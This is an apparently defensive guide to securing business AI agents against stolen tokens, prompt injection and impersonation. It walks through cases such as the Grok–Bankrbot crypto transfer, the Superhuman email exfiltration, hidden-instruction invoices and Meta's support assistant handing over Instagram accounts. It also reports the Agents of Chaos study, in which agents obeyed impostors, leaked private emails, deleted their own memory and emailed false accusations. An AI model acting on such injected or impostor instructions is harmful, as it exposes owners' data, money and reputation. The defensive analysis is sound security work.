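In the largest of these three failures, the attacker used stolen credentials rather than tricking a model. Drift, made by the sales-software company Salesloft, is a chat agent that businesses put on their websites. Many of these businesses had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. Google's threat intelligence group reported that between 8 and 18 August 2025, an attacker used stolen Drift OAuth tokens to export data from the Salesforce accounts of numerous companies. Google's researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

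Salesloft later said that an intruder had access to its GitHub account between March and June, then reached Drift's cloud systems and took the customers' tokens. Strong passwords and login codes didn't protect those customers, because a token gives access without another login.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens for Salesforce, which closed that route. But the attacker had already exported records that included support cases, and had searched them for passwords and cloud keys that people had pasted in. The internet company Cloudflare found 104 of its API tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all. Okta, which sells login systems, had restricted the network addresses from which its token would work, so Salesforce blocked the attacker. An owner who can set such a restriction should do so, because a supplier that holds tokens for hundreds of customers is an obvious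 target and the customers have little say in how it stores them.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, many of them running on OpenClaw, opened in January 2026. Within days, researchers at the security company Wiz found that they could read and change its production database without logging in. Moltbook's web pages contained a database key. That is normal for the database product it used, as long as access rules limit what each visitor can reach, but Moltbook had not set up those rules.

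Moltbook's database held about 1.5 million API tokens for agents, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. Anyone with an agent's token could have posted as that agent. Some messages contained keys for other services, which agents had shared in plain text. The 1.5 million agents belonged to only about 17,000 people, so there were far fewer owners at risk than tokens. Moltbook fixed the vulnerability within hours of hearing from Wiz, though it took several attempts. Its first fixes stopped outsiders from reading the main tables but still let them alter posts.

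An owner can't inspect the database of every service an agent joins, but can store keys where the agent never sees them. The agent then can't paste them into a private message, so storing keys this way would have kept those other keys out of Moltbook's database.

The Muse flaw became public on 21 September 2026, four days after Meta released a Mac version of the app. The security researcher Patrick Wardle showed that malware already running on a user's Mac could divert traffic from the app's dictation feature and capture the token that controls the user's agent. The malware needed no special permission from the operating system. In his demonstration, Wardle used the hijacked session to locate a linked iPhone and start a Bluetooth scan on it.

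Meta fixed the app within a day by removing the setting that allowed the diversion, and Wardle confirmed the fix. David Singleton of Meta stressed that nobody could exploit the flaw remotely. Wardle replied, in effect, that a remote attacker could get onto the machine without much difficulty, because a fake help page can persuade someone to paste in a command that lets the attacker run programs there. Columbus describes no thefts by criminals. Muse had passed 2.5 million downloads by then, but that figure covers far more than the Mac app, so it is a poor guide to how many people were exposed.

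Wardle captured the token for Muse itself. He did not break into Meta's separate credential store, which was not at fault. Anyone with that token could give orders to an agent already connected to its owner's other accounts, without needing the credentials for any of them. The login to an agent therefore needs at least as much protection as the most important account connected to it.

### Standards for agent identity

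No common standard yet lets a service recognise an agent, confirm whose it is and check what that person has allowed it to do. Several groups are working on parts of the problem, mostly by adapting OAuth and other existing methods.

The US government's AI Agent Standards Initiative began on 17 February 2026 with NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. NIST plans to support industry-led standards, encourage open-source protocols, and fund or conduct research into agent security and identity. The centre that leads the initiative was then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, uses its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

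Work on agent identity is still at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a possible NIST project and asks for comments. One of its questions, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, is whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for only one task. A permanent identity gives the owner a longer record to examine but leaves more for a thief to reuse. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), and NIST now plans a project to demonstrate working methods. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarizes the responses and still invites comments.

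In September 2026, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that they cover issuing, checking and revoking tokens, including API tokens. The guidelines are for federal agencies and their cloud suppliers, but they address the problems that Drift's customers had.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is further along, because developers can already build to its rules. The July 2026 version of its *Authorization* (2026) uses the OAuth steps described above for connections over the web. Each token must specify the one tool server it is for. A server must refuse tokens meant for another server and must not pass on the tokens it receives. These rules make it harder for a compromised tool to use an agent's access to another tool, and remove one way of creating a confused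 deputy.

The protocol also lets an agent start with a few scopes and request more when a task requires them, which is better than requesting everything at the start. However, the software is supposed to request its old scopes along with the new ones so that it doesn't lose any. As a result, an agent that needed a permission once in March may still hold it in December. An owner can remove unused scopes by occasionally disconnecting the agent and reconnecting it with only the ones it uses.

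Supporting MCP doesn't guarantee any of this, because authorisation is optional in the protocol. Its authorisation rules also don't apply to a tool server that runs on the owner's computer and communicates directly with the agent. Such a server takes its credentials from its local environment, so its security depends on how the owner has set up the machine. Before connecting a tool, an owner should find out whether it runs this way and what credential it will use.

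In April, the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, announced a technical working group on how an agent should sign in for a person (FIDO Alliance, 2026). It also announced work on payments that draws on proposals from Google and Mastercard. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair the technical working group. *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* explains that the group aims to let agents sign in without holding the user's actual credentials, and to let the user see what the agents did and revoke their access.

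In August, NIST described this kind of work as still in its early phases. In September, FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that nobody yet had a reliable way to confirm who or what is behind an agent's transaction. A company can keep a register of its own agents and issue credentials to each, but a shop that receives an order from a customer's agent has no such register to consult. If the customer has given the agent a password, the shop may not be able to tell the agent from the customer. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords with their agents until the secure method is also easy.

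## Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

Careful handling makes the candle shop's payment key harder to steal, but an outsider can still use it if the shop's agent follows instructions in a customer's message. How often that happens depends on who can write text that the agent reads, how many of them try to plant instructions, and how reliably the model ignores those instructions.

### Why models confuse data with instructions

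The model receives the owner's instructions and outsiders' words as one long sequence of text. The harness usually puts markers around each part, and developers train models to give the owner's part more weight. But nothing enforces this learned weighting, so any part of the sequence can influence what the model writes next.

Databases once had a similar problem. Programs built database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor could type something that the database would run. Programmers largely solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no separate place for text that it should only read.

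Willison (2025) quotes the security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, who reject three common defenses. They argue that if the software marks where untrusted text begins and ends, an attacker can include the same marks. If the model ranks some instructions above others, an attacker can claim the higher rank. Adding a second model gives the attacker a second target. The last objection is too broad for the candle shop's split between reader and writer. The reader is a second target, but it has no credentials, and the writer receives only a short form.

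Honest messages also contain instructions. A customer may write, "Please send the replacement to my work address." The agent should do this if the order belongs to the sender and refuse if it belongs to someone else. It therefore can't ignore every request in a message. It has to judge whether the sender is entitled to ask, and it often can't tell from the text alone.

The account's owner may never see the attack. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* gives the example of an email that looks like a supplier's enquiry but contains instructions that the agent can read and the user can't see.

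### How outsiders' text reaches an account agent

| Channel | Who can write there | What the owner may overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | Usually anyone with an account on the service | Old posts keep receiving new comments |
| Mentions | Anyone who tags the account | A tag can bring in a whole conversation between strangers |
| Private messages | Often anyone, though some services hold strangers' messages back | Perhaps only the agent ever reads them |
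| Email | Anyone who has the address | A trusted colleague may forward a stranger's words, and attachments contain text too |
| Calendar invitations | Often anyone who has the address | An event may appear before the owner accepts it |
| Web pages | The site's operator and anyone who can post a review or comment there | The agent may pick the page itself from search results |
| Other agents' posts | Whoever controls or has hijacked the other agent | One agent may repeat what an outsider told it |

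According to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026), attackers already hide instructions in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages, and criminals are developing tools for this purpose.

Willison's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes a flaw in the email assistant Superhuman. When a user asked only for a summary of recent mail, one untrusted message could make the assistant send an attacker the contents of dozens of others, including financial, legal and medical emails. A rule about which outside sites the assistant could load images from failed to prevent this. Superhuman treated the flaw as urgent and fixed it.

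The candle shop's posting agent reads no messages, so attackers can't reach it through most of these channels. The shop's owner should still check what the catalogue contains. If the shop's software adds customer reviews to the product pages, and the agent reads those pages before it writes a post, any customer can add text to what it reads.

### The Grok and Bankrbot transfer

On 4 May 2026, an outsider used a public reply from one agent, Grok, to make another, Bankrbot, send away cryptocurrency worth roughly $150,000 to $200,000. Grok, xAI's chatbot, has an account on X and answers people who tag it. Bankrbot is the X account of Bankr, a service that lets people send cryptocurrency by writing a post in plain language.

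Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and the one it created for Grok's account held a large amount of a cryptocurrency called DRB. Bankr's developer, who uses the name 0xDeployer, explained that whoever controls the X account also controls the wallet. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, 0xDeployer added that the wallet had no administrator at xAI. A post from Grok's account could therefore work as a payment order, although Grok's job was only to answer questions.

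BeInCrypto reports that the attacker first widened the wallet's permissions by giving it a Bankr Club Membership, a digital pass recorded on a blockchain, which unlocked Bankr's full set of transfer tools. An outsider could thus expand what Grok's account was able to do by sending it a gift. The account holder did not have to review new permissions before they took effect, and the wallet had no administrator who could have done so.

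The attacker then sent Grok a public message containing a disguised payment instruction. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, the missing control was a check that would decode and classify such text before Grok published an answer.

Grok turned the message into plain English and posted the result, including the tag that alerts Bankrbot to a post. Explaining an obscure message is a normal task for a chatbot, and the answer would have been harmless if no other program had been monitoring posts for that tag. Nothing checked Grok's outgoing text for commands that another program might carry out.

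Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's holder and sent 3 billion DRB to the attacker. A list of approved recipients, a spending limit or a person's confirmation could have stopped or reduced the transfer. An earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored every reply from Grok, because the developers had foreseen that one model might pass an injection to another. They left this block out when they rewrote the agent.

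Bankr's missing controls mattered most because Bankr could have limited which posts it treated as orders and how much money one order could move. It could not control what strangers wrote to Grok or how Grok answered.

The published accounts agree on the outline but differ on some details:

- **The value.** CryptoSlate puts the transfer at $155,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto gives roughly $150,000 for the loss and nearly $174,000 for the coins' value at the time. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* gives about $200,000.
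- **The gift.** BeInCrypto treats the membership as what unlocked the transfer. CryptoSlate is more cautious and presents it as one part of the wallet's permissions.
- **The message.** The attacker's post has since disappeared, so CryptoSlate had to rely on other people's descriptions of how it disguised the instruction.
- **The return.** 0xDeployer said that 80% of the funds had come back and that the DRB community would discuss the rest. CryptoSlate mentions reports that the attacker was keeping some as an informal reward for finding the flaw. A group called the DRB Task Force rejected that version. It called the episode theft, and said that the attacker offered to return the 80% only after the community had found out the attacker's personal details.

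If the Task Force is right, the money came back because the attacker was careless about anonymity. An owner can't count on that.

Bankr has since added a stronger block on Grok's account. It also pointed owners to optional controls, including API keys with limited permissions and a switch that stops Bankr from acting on replies on X. These controls would have done little for Grok's wallet, because an owner has to set them up and apparently nobody was looking after the wallet.

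The case also complicates the choice of scope, because a permission to post becomes a permission to pay if another service treats the account's posts as orders. Similarly, if the candle shop's wax supplier ships whatever is ordered from the shop's email address, an agent that can send email from that address can also spend money. Before issuing a credential, the owner should list the people and programs that act on the account's posts or emails.

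### Attempts and successes

The Grok transfer was a successful attack. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* classifies it as an incident because someone lost property. Most other public reports describe attempts, which are much easier to count because a security company can find a hostile message without knowing what any agent did after reading it.

The clearest recent attempt on business accounts is an invoice fraud that Sublime Security, an email-security company, observed on 22 October 2026. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* lists the company's 26 October report on the campaign, and *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the findings. The emails went mainly to financial controllers and appeared to come from the target's chief executive or a co-founder. They carried invoices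 for about $88,000 in the name of a cybersecurity company. Fake earlier messages made the request look like part of an ongoing conversation.

The email looked like a familiar kind of fraud to a human reader, but an agent could also find a hidden instruction in it to forward the invoice to an address that appeared to belong to the company's own accounts department. Forwarding an invoice is a routine task for an email agent, so a rule that requires approval only before payments would not have stopped it.

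Sublime tried the email on several models. Some did not mention the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some identified the attack and recommended reporting it. Trent does not describe any agent forwarding one of these invoices for a real company, or any company paying one.

The campaign is notable because it targeted an agent that could act. In June, *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) reported that almost all the injections Sublime was seeing tried to make AI security tools classify a bad email as harmless. In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that another security company, Barracuda, had found phishing emails meant to manipulate both people and their AI assistants. Attackers also use web pages. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content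 Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text intended to make agents pay in cryptocurrency.

On social networks, the best-known count comes from Moltbook, the network for AI agents whose database exposed its users' credentials. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) cites an assessment that found 506 prompt injections in the site's first 72 hours, or about seven an hour. Some tried to make agents upvote posts, follow accounts or send requests to other services. One actor was responsible for most of them, so the total is better evidence of how easily one person can produce attacks than of how many attackers there were. The total also doesn't measure how many agents obeyed the messages.

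Tran explains why such a network is especially risky for an agent with access to real accounts. Each agent's output becomes another's input, so an injection can spread from one agent to the next. A hijacked agent also keeps its permissions on other services, so an attacker who reaches it through a forum post may be able to use its owner's inbox and calendar. Some injections take effect only later, which matters most for agents that run on a schedule.

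In April 2026, Google searched the wider web for injections using Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found that many apparent attacks were research papers, blog posts and security articles about the subject. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's conclusion that advanced attacks were not common and that attackers had apparently not yet used the published research at scale. But Google left social media, where the agents in this reference spend much of their time, for a separate study. The invoice campaign is also six months more recent than Google's search.

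The small number of confirmed successes is only mildly reassuring. An owner could easily miss one extra email forwarded by an agent, and a company that does notice has reasons to keep quiet. But much of the evidence of attempts comes from companies that sell protection against them. The reports show that attackers are trying, but they don't give a rate that the candle shop could apply to its own inbox.

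### Measured attack success rates

Developers test their models by attacking them, and publish some of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. An attack success rate means little without the setting, the number of attempts and the attacker's skill.

Anthropic's best-known figure dates from November 2025, when it reported that about 1% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in its browser extension with safeguards on. The attacker was an automated system that combined techniques already known to work, adapted as it went, and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Because the rate is a share of attacks, it doesn't show in how many environments at least one attack succeeded. Anthropic called 1% a meaningful risk and said that no browser agent was immune.

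The next results varied far more by setting. VentureBeat reports the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from the model's system card of February 2026. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, by hugobowne, reports those for Claude Mythos Preview from Anthropic's *System Card* of April 2026.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
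| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | Up to 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | Up to 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Operating a computer, with extended thinking | 1 | 0.43% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | ART, a benchmark of prompt injections | 1 | 0.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | ART | Up to 100 | 4.8% |
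| Google's Gemini models | ART, as run for Anthropic's card | Up to 100 | Up to 75.6% |

Where the table gives "up to" a number of attempts, the rate is the share of tests in which at least one of those attempts succeeded. The Gemini figure is the worst result among the Google models that Anthropic included in April, and Google may have improved on it since. Figures from different developers' own cards, including OpenAI's, are comparable only if the attacker, the setting and the number of attempts match.

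Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding environment, but more than a sixth of single attacks succeeded when it worked through a screen, so choosing a model by its headline score is risky. An agent that runs a social account through a logged-in browser is closer to the second case. That is another reason to prefer an API connection, which also allows a narrower credential.

Models have improved quickly. In the computer-use test, the success rate of a single attack fell by a factor of about 40 between February and April. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported that the model's resistance to injection had improved most in coding, computer use and browsing. Newer models have followed, and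 the November card also covers prompt injection (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). The April rates are therefore probably too high for Anthropic's current models, but they may be too low for a cheap or old model, which a small business could easily end up with if its agent software lets it choose.

None of these tests used a shop's inbox. The testers' attacks may be cleverer than those a candle shop receives, or they may omit one that works particularly well on an agent handling refunds.

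### What training and filters contribute

Anthropic describes two main defences in its browser product. During training, it shows the model simulated web pages containing injected instructions and rewards the model for recognising them and refusing to follow them. It also runs classifiers, which are separate models that scan untrusted content for signs of an attack, such as hidden text, altered images or misleading buttons. When a classifier detects a possible attack, the system adjusts how the main model behaves.

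Training works on any channel and needs no effort from the owner. It probably accounts for much of the fall in the measured rates, though general improvements in the models may have helped too. But it only makes the model less likely to obey an attacker, because the model learns from examples and an attacker can look for a message unlike any of them. Anthropic says human researchers are still better than automated systems at finding new kinds of attack, so a good score against an automated attacker may overstate the model's resistance.

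Filters add a second chance to catch an attack, but a persistent attacker can still get through. With safeguards on, for example, the share of Opus 4.6 tests breached within 200 attempts fell from 78.6% to 57.1%, which is still more than half.

A filter that uses a language model to read text is itself vulnerable to injection, and the emails that Scholten and Filar describe were written to exploit this. Simpler software avoids the problem for one type of attack. Before the message reaches the model, it can remove any text that a human reader couldn't see, as Trent recommends. This would have removed the hidden instruction from the fake invoices, but it doesn't stop visible instructions.

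Filters also flag honest messages by mistake, as Google's search of the web suggests. Suppose the candle shop used a filter that wrongly flagged 1% of honest messages. With about 200 comments and messages a day, it would hold back roughly two honest ones daily. If the shop receives one hostile message a day, most of the quarantined messages will be harmless, and the owner may stop checking them carefully. A looser setting would reduce false alarms but let more attacks through.

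Mails.ai, an email service for agents, gives each incoming message a prompt-injection risk score between 0 and 1, but delivers the message whatever the score and leaves the customer's software to decide what to do (*Prompt-injection scanning on every inbound*). It advises customers to stop at a high score but never to take a low one as proof of safety. Unless the account owner writes a rule for high scores, risky messages are labelled but not blocked.

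Sublime Security, which has a product to sell, also says that no complete technical solution currently exists. Both defences are still worth having because they require little from the owner and stop many attacks. But neither helps much when a person openly asks for something they aren't entitled to, since the message may contain nothing that looks like an injection.

### Repeated exposure

A small risk per message adds up for an agent that reads messages every day. Suppose that each hostile message has a 1% chance of succeeding and that the candle shop receives one a day. Both numbers are hypothetical. The chance that the agent resists one message is 0.99. If the messages are independent, the chance that it resists all 90 in three months is 0.99 multiplied by itself 90 times, or 0.99⁹⁰, which is about 0.40. The chance of at least one success is the remainder:

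1 − 0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 60%

At 0.1% per message, the same calculation gives about 9%. The table adds a longer period and a busier attacker.

| Chance that one hostile message succeeds | Hostile messages a day | At least one success in 90 days | At least one success in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 60% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 9% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 59% | 97% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.9% | 4% |

If a model is ten times as resistant to injections, the 90-day risk falls from 60% to 9%, but an attacker who sends ten times as many messages brings it back to about 60%. Attackers can easily send that many more messages. On Moltbook, one actor was behind most of the injections.

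Real attacks don't fit the formula's assumption that each message has the same chance of success whatever happened to the earlier ones, and published tests show how large the resulting error can be. On the ART benchmark, single attacks on Mythos Preview succeeded 0.6% of the time. With 100 independent attempts, at least one would have succeeded in about 45% of tests, but the measured figure was 4.8%. Single attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time. At that rate, about eight independent attempts would have produced the 78.6% success rate measured by the 200th attempt.

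The likely reason is that some attacks suit a particular model and task, while others hardly ever work, however often the attacker repeats them. In an extreme case, 1% of attack messages would always work on the shop's agent and the other 99% never would. An attacker who picked one message at random and sent it every day for 90 days would have a 1% chance of succeeding at least once, not 60%, but a message that worked would work all 90 times.

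The formula can also understate the risk. An attacker may learn from the agent's replies and improve the next message. Because many businesses use the same few models, an attacker can also find a message that works against one business and send it to the others, and its chance of success will then be far above the average in any system card. The formula may also overstate how much a filter helps, because the messages that get past the filter may come from more skilled attackers and so be better than average at fooling the model too. A filter that stops nine hostile messages in ten may therefore reduce the shop's risk by less than the difference between the first and second rows of the table.

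The candle shop's owner can't know which of these errors is larger, so 60% and 9% are rough guides to scale, not forecasts. Even 9% is worrying if the owner uses a single agent, as originally planned, because one successful attack could expose customers' addresses. With the reader and writer separated, the same attack produces a wrongly completed form.

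## Checking who is giving the agent orders

An outsider can also misuse the candle shop's agent without using hidden instructions. They might quote another customer's order number and ask the agent to send the parcel to a new address. Filters and training against prompt injection offer little help, because the same request would be fine if it came from the customer who placed the order.

Before the agent acts on such a request, software has to check who is asking (authentication) and whether that person is allowed to request the action (authorisation). Hidden instructions can get past both checks. In the Grok transfer, for example, Bankrbot correctly recognised the account that posted the payment order, but an outsider had supplied the words. Open requests usually succeed simply because nothing reliably checks who is asking.

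### Meta's support assistant

In spring 2026, outsiders took over other people's Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant for access. An update to Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) dates the assistant's release to 19 March 2026. Meta's product page, *Customer support*, says the assistant can help with password resets and act directly for the user. Because Meta had given it a part in resetting logins, people could lose their accounts through an agent they had never connected or used.

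404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports that hackers said they asked Meta's AI assistant to change the email address linked to a target's account. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which the assistant sent a one-time code to the new address, and the code then allowed a password reset. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot* reports that TechCrunch confirmed the mailbox in the video had received the code. But the code proved only that the hacker could read mail at an address the hacker had just supplied, not who owned the Instagram account.

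The system also seems to have relied on the requester's location, which the hackers disguised. An unusual location is a good reason to distrust a request, but a familiar one is weak evidence that the account's owner sent it, since many other people live nearby.

Krebs on Security reports that hackers briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force with pro-Iranian images. The White House account had not posted since 2017. Most reports attribute its takeover to the assistant. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that Meta disputed this but confirmed that the account had been hacked. Other hackers wanted short usernames, which collectors buy. The people who posted the video claimed the names they had taken were worth more than half a million dollars.

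The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected in total. It dates the start of the breach to 17 April and Meta's discovery to 31 May, so the hackers had about six weeks. They may have had longer, because Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites 404 Media's finding that Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March.

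The total of 20,225 is probably a little too high. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, reports 37 users in that state. Meta counted accounts that lacked two-factor authentication, whose passwords someone had reset through the tool, and that an intruder had probably entered. It called the 37 an upper bound because some of the people who logged in may have been the real owners. If Meta counted the same way elsewhere, 20,225 is also an upper bound, although this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* presents it as a minimum.

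Meta says it disabled the tool on the day it discovered the attacks and cancelled the outstanding reset links. It also made affected account holders authenticate themselves before regaining access. It planned to fix the faulty check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms.

Some users reported new takeovers after Meta announced on 1 June that it had solved the problem. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* relays a claim from a Telegram group that Meta had only removed a button and left the underlying route open. Meta contradicts this in its letter, saying it took the vulnerable code out of use on 31 May. Some of the later reports may concern accounts that hackers had entered earlier, but the published evidence isn't enough to tell.

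### Whether two-factor authentication helped

Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from the owner's phone. MacRumors (2026) reported early on that the attack appeared to bypass it in some cases. Engadget corrected its article on 10 June to say that hackers had triggered password resets on accounts with two-factor authentication but had not got into those accounts. Meta said the same in its letter, and so did the hackers who released the video, according to Krebs on Security.

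Android Authority reports that Jane Manchun Wong, known for examining the code of popular apps, lost a secondary account after Meta had announced its fix, even though the account had two-factor authentication switched on.

Two-factor authentication probably stopped this particular attack, since the hackers were showing off their method and had little reason to understate what it could do. The article doesn't establish how the intruder got into Wong's account, so it may have been through a different method. Some early reports may also have come from owners who found that a stranger had reset their password and assumed the stranger had got in as well.

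The second proof probably worked because it didn't depend on the support conversation. Changing the password gave the hacker one of the two things needed to log in, and the owner still had the other.

### A bug or a bad design

In its letter, Meta says that the assistant "worked properly and functioned as intended". It blames a bug in a separate code path, which failed to check that the email address the requester supplied matched the one on the account. If Meta is right, the language model made little difference, because an ordinary web form connected to the same code would have sent the reset link to the same wrong address.

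Critics blame the decision to use a language model at all. Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta’s AI Chatbot*, argues that Meta had probably blocked this tactic, but that many others exist and nobody can block them as a class. He considers such chatbots "not trustworthy enough for this application". Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that chatbots are as easy to persuade as the human support staff whom criminals already trick into granting access. Willison (2026) thought the attack hardly counted as prompt injection, and concluded more narrowly that a support bot should never be able to hand over an account in a single step.

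If the code sends reset links only to the registered email address, the wording of the request makes no difference. Comparing two addresses requires no judgement, so the check works even though Schneier is right that nobody can list every way of persuading a model. Meta's explanation is therefore the better account of which control failed. A reader who commented on Schneier's post proposed the same check and added that the assistant should have no direct access to the secret that authorises a reset.

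It still understates the design's flaws. A simple test, requesting a reset link at an unregistered address, should have exposed the bug before any hacker did. Meta also can't rely on matching addresses alone, because some people need account recovery after losing their old email address. Someone or something has to decide which of them are telling the truth. If the model decides, it becomes the identity check, and Schneier's objection applies in full. A model can reasonably explain the recovery process and collect the details, but ordinary code or a trained person should decide who owns the account.

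### Agents that obeyed strangers

Meta built its assistant to serve strangers. In *Agents of Chaos*, the February 2026 study by Shapira and colleagues, personal agents often obeyed people other than their owners, even though a personal agent has one owner and might be expected to obey only that person.

The six agents ran on OpenClaw. They had email, access to the group-chat service Discord, control of their own virtual machines, a memory that lasted between sessions, and the ability to rewrite their own instructions. Four used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers probed them for two weeks and describe eleven cases in which something went wrong.

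In the simplest cases, the person making the request used no disguise. Two agents, Doug and Mira, did most of what a researcher with no authority over them asked, including listing files and transferring data. They refused mainly the requests that looked openly suspicious. Another researcher told an agent called Ash that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash supplied 124 records, most of them unrelated to that researcher, and later the full text of nine emails.

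The agents seem to have judged requests more by how harmful they sounded than by whether the person was entitled to make them. The researchers gave one agent, Jarvis, a mailbox containing an invented owner's bank account number, medical details and Social Security number. Jarvis refused when an outsider asked directly for the Social Security number. When the outsider asked for the whole email, Jarvis sent it, including the Social Security number. A rule that the outsider could not read the owner's mail would have covered both requests.

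In another test, a researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of Ash's owner. Ash noticed the trick in the channel where they had already been talking, because the researcher's Discord user ID had not changed. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier exchange, and Ash accepted them as its owner. On the researcher's orders, Ash deleted the files that held its memory and settings, changed its name and reassigned administrative access.

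A researcher later used the same disguise to tell Ash to warn everyone it could reach that someone was dangerous. Ash emailed the false accusation to its contacts, and several participants wrote to ask about it within minutes. A business agent that did this could expose its owner to a libel claim.

Shapira and colleagues suggest giving the agent its owner's permanent user ID as well as the owner's name. This would help on Discord, though they note that other services may not have IDs that are as stable. The harness can do better by comparing the IDs before the model sees the message, so the result doesn't depend on the model's memory or its response to a friendly tone.

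The researchers also describe failed attempts. One agent refused to spread disguised instructions to other agents and did not obey text made to look like commands from an administrator. Jarvis, which had disclosed the private emails, refused to alter them on the server. Several researchers failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one succeeded through a new channel.

In one of the failed attacks, a researcher emailed Doug and Mira claiming to be their real owner, and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord and email accounts. Both agents refused to cooperate, but their method of checking the claim was flawed. They messaged the Discord account to ask whether it still belonged to the owner, and accepted the reply that it did. A thief in control of the account would have given the same answer. The agents also encouraged each other, although both were relying on the same account.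 They happened to be right, but a real owner who had lost the account would have had no way to convince them.

The study can't show how often these failures occur, and the researchers did not record every unsuccessful attempt. The agents also had far more access than a careful owner would grant, and newer models may be harder to fool. The cases don't support ranking the two models either, because different people tried different things on each. The study does show that a capable model with a named owner may still obey someone else, and that an attempt can succeed in a new channel after several have failed in an old one.

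Shapira and colleagues attribute much of this to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a consistent representation of whom the agent serves, whom it merely talks to and what it owes each of them. Without one, their agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, recently or forcefully. An owner can't add such a representation to someone else's model, but software can keep a list of people and what each may request, which is enough for most business accounts.

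### Tying each action to a verified person

The candle shop's list might look like this.

| Who is asking | How the software knows | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | It doesn't need to know | Answer questions from the public catalogue |
| A customer | The sender's permanent account ID, which the shop has linked to a customer record | Look up that customer's orders and refund them within the limit |
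| An employee who packs orders | A staff login | Mark an order as sent |
| The owner | A login on a separate control page, with two-factor authentication | Change the agent's instructions |

The second row takes some work to set up. Instagram identifies the account that sent a message, but the customer placed the order on the shop's website with an email address. When someone first asks about an order, the software can send a code to the address on that order and ask the customer to enter it on the shop's website. It then links the Instagram account's ID to the customer record, so later messages from that account need no code. The software must never send the code to an address the sender has just supplied, as Meta's system did.

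Suppose a linked customer asks for a refund on order 1182. The writer proposes the refund, naming only the order and the amount. The software looks up who placed the order and compares that person with the customer linked to the conversation. If they differ, it refuses the refund, however convincing the message was. The refund tool has no field for naming a different customer, so an outsider gains nothing by persuading the model that they are that customer.

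The software should repeat this comparison for every action and in every new conversation. Ash, for example, did not carry its earlier suspicion over into the private channel. A display name, profile picture, job title or statement such as "I'm the owner's assistant" should never change what the software permits. A sender can forge the address on an email, so the shop's owner should give the agent its orders through the control page, even if email would be more convenient.

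An account ID shows which account sent a message, but not who is using it. If hackers had taken over a customer's Instagram account in May 2026, the shop's software would have recognised the account and let them continue. The damage depends on what they could ask for. A thief gains nothing from a refund to the card that paid for the order, though it may cost the shop money. But a thief could have a replacement candle sent to a new address, so a change of address deserves another check even when the ID is correct.

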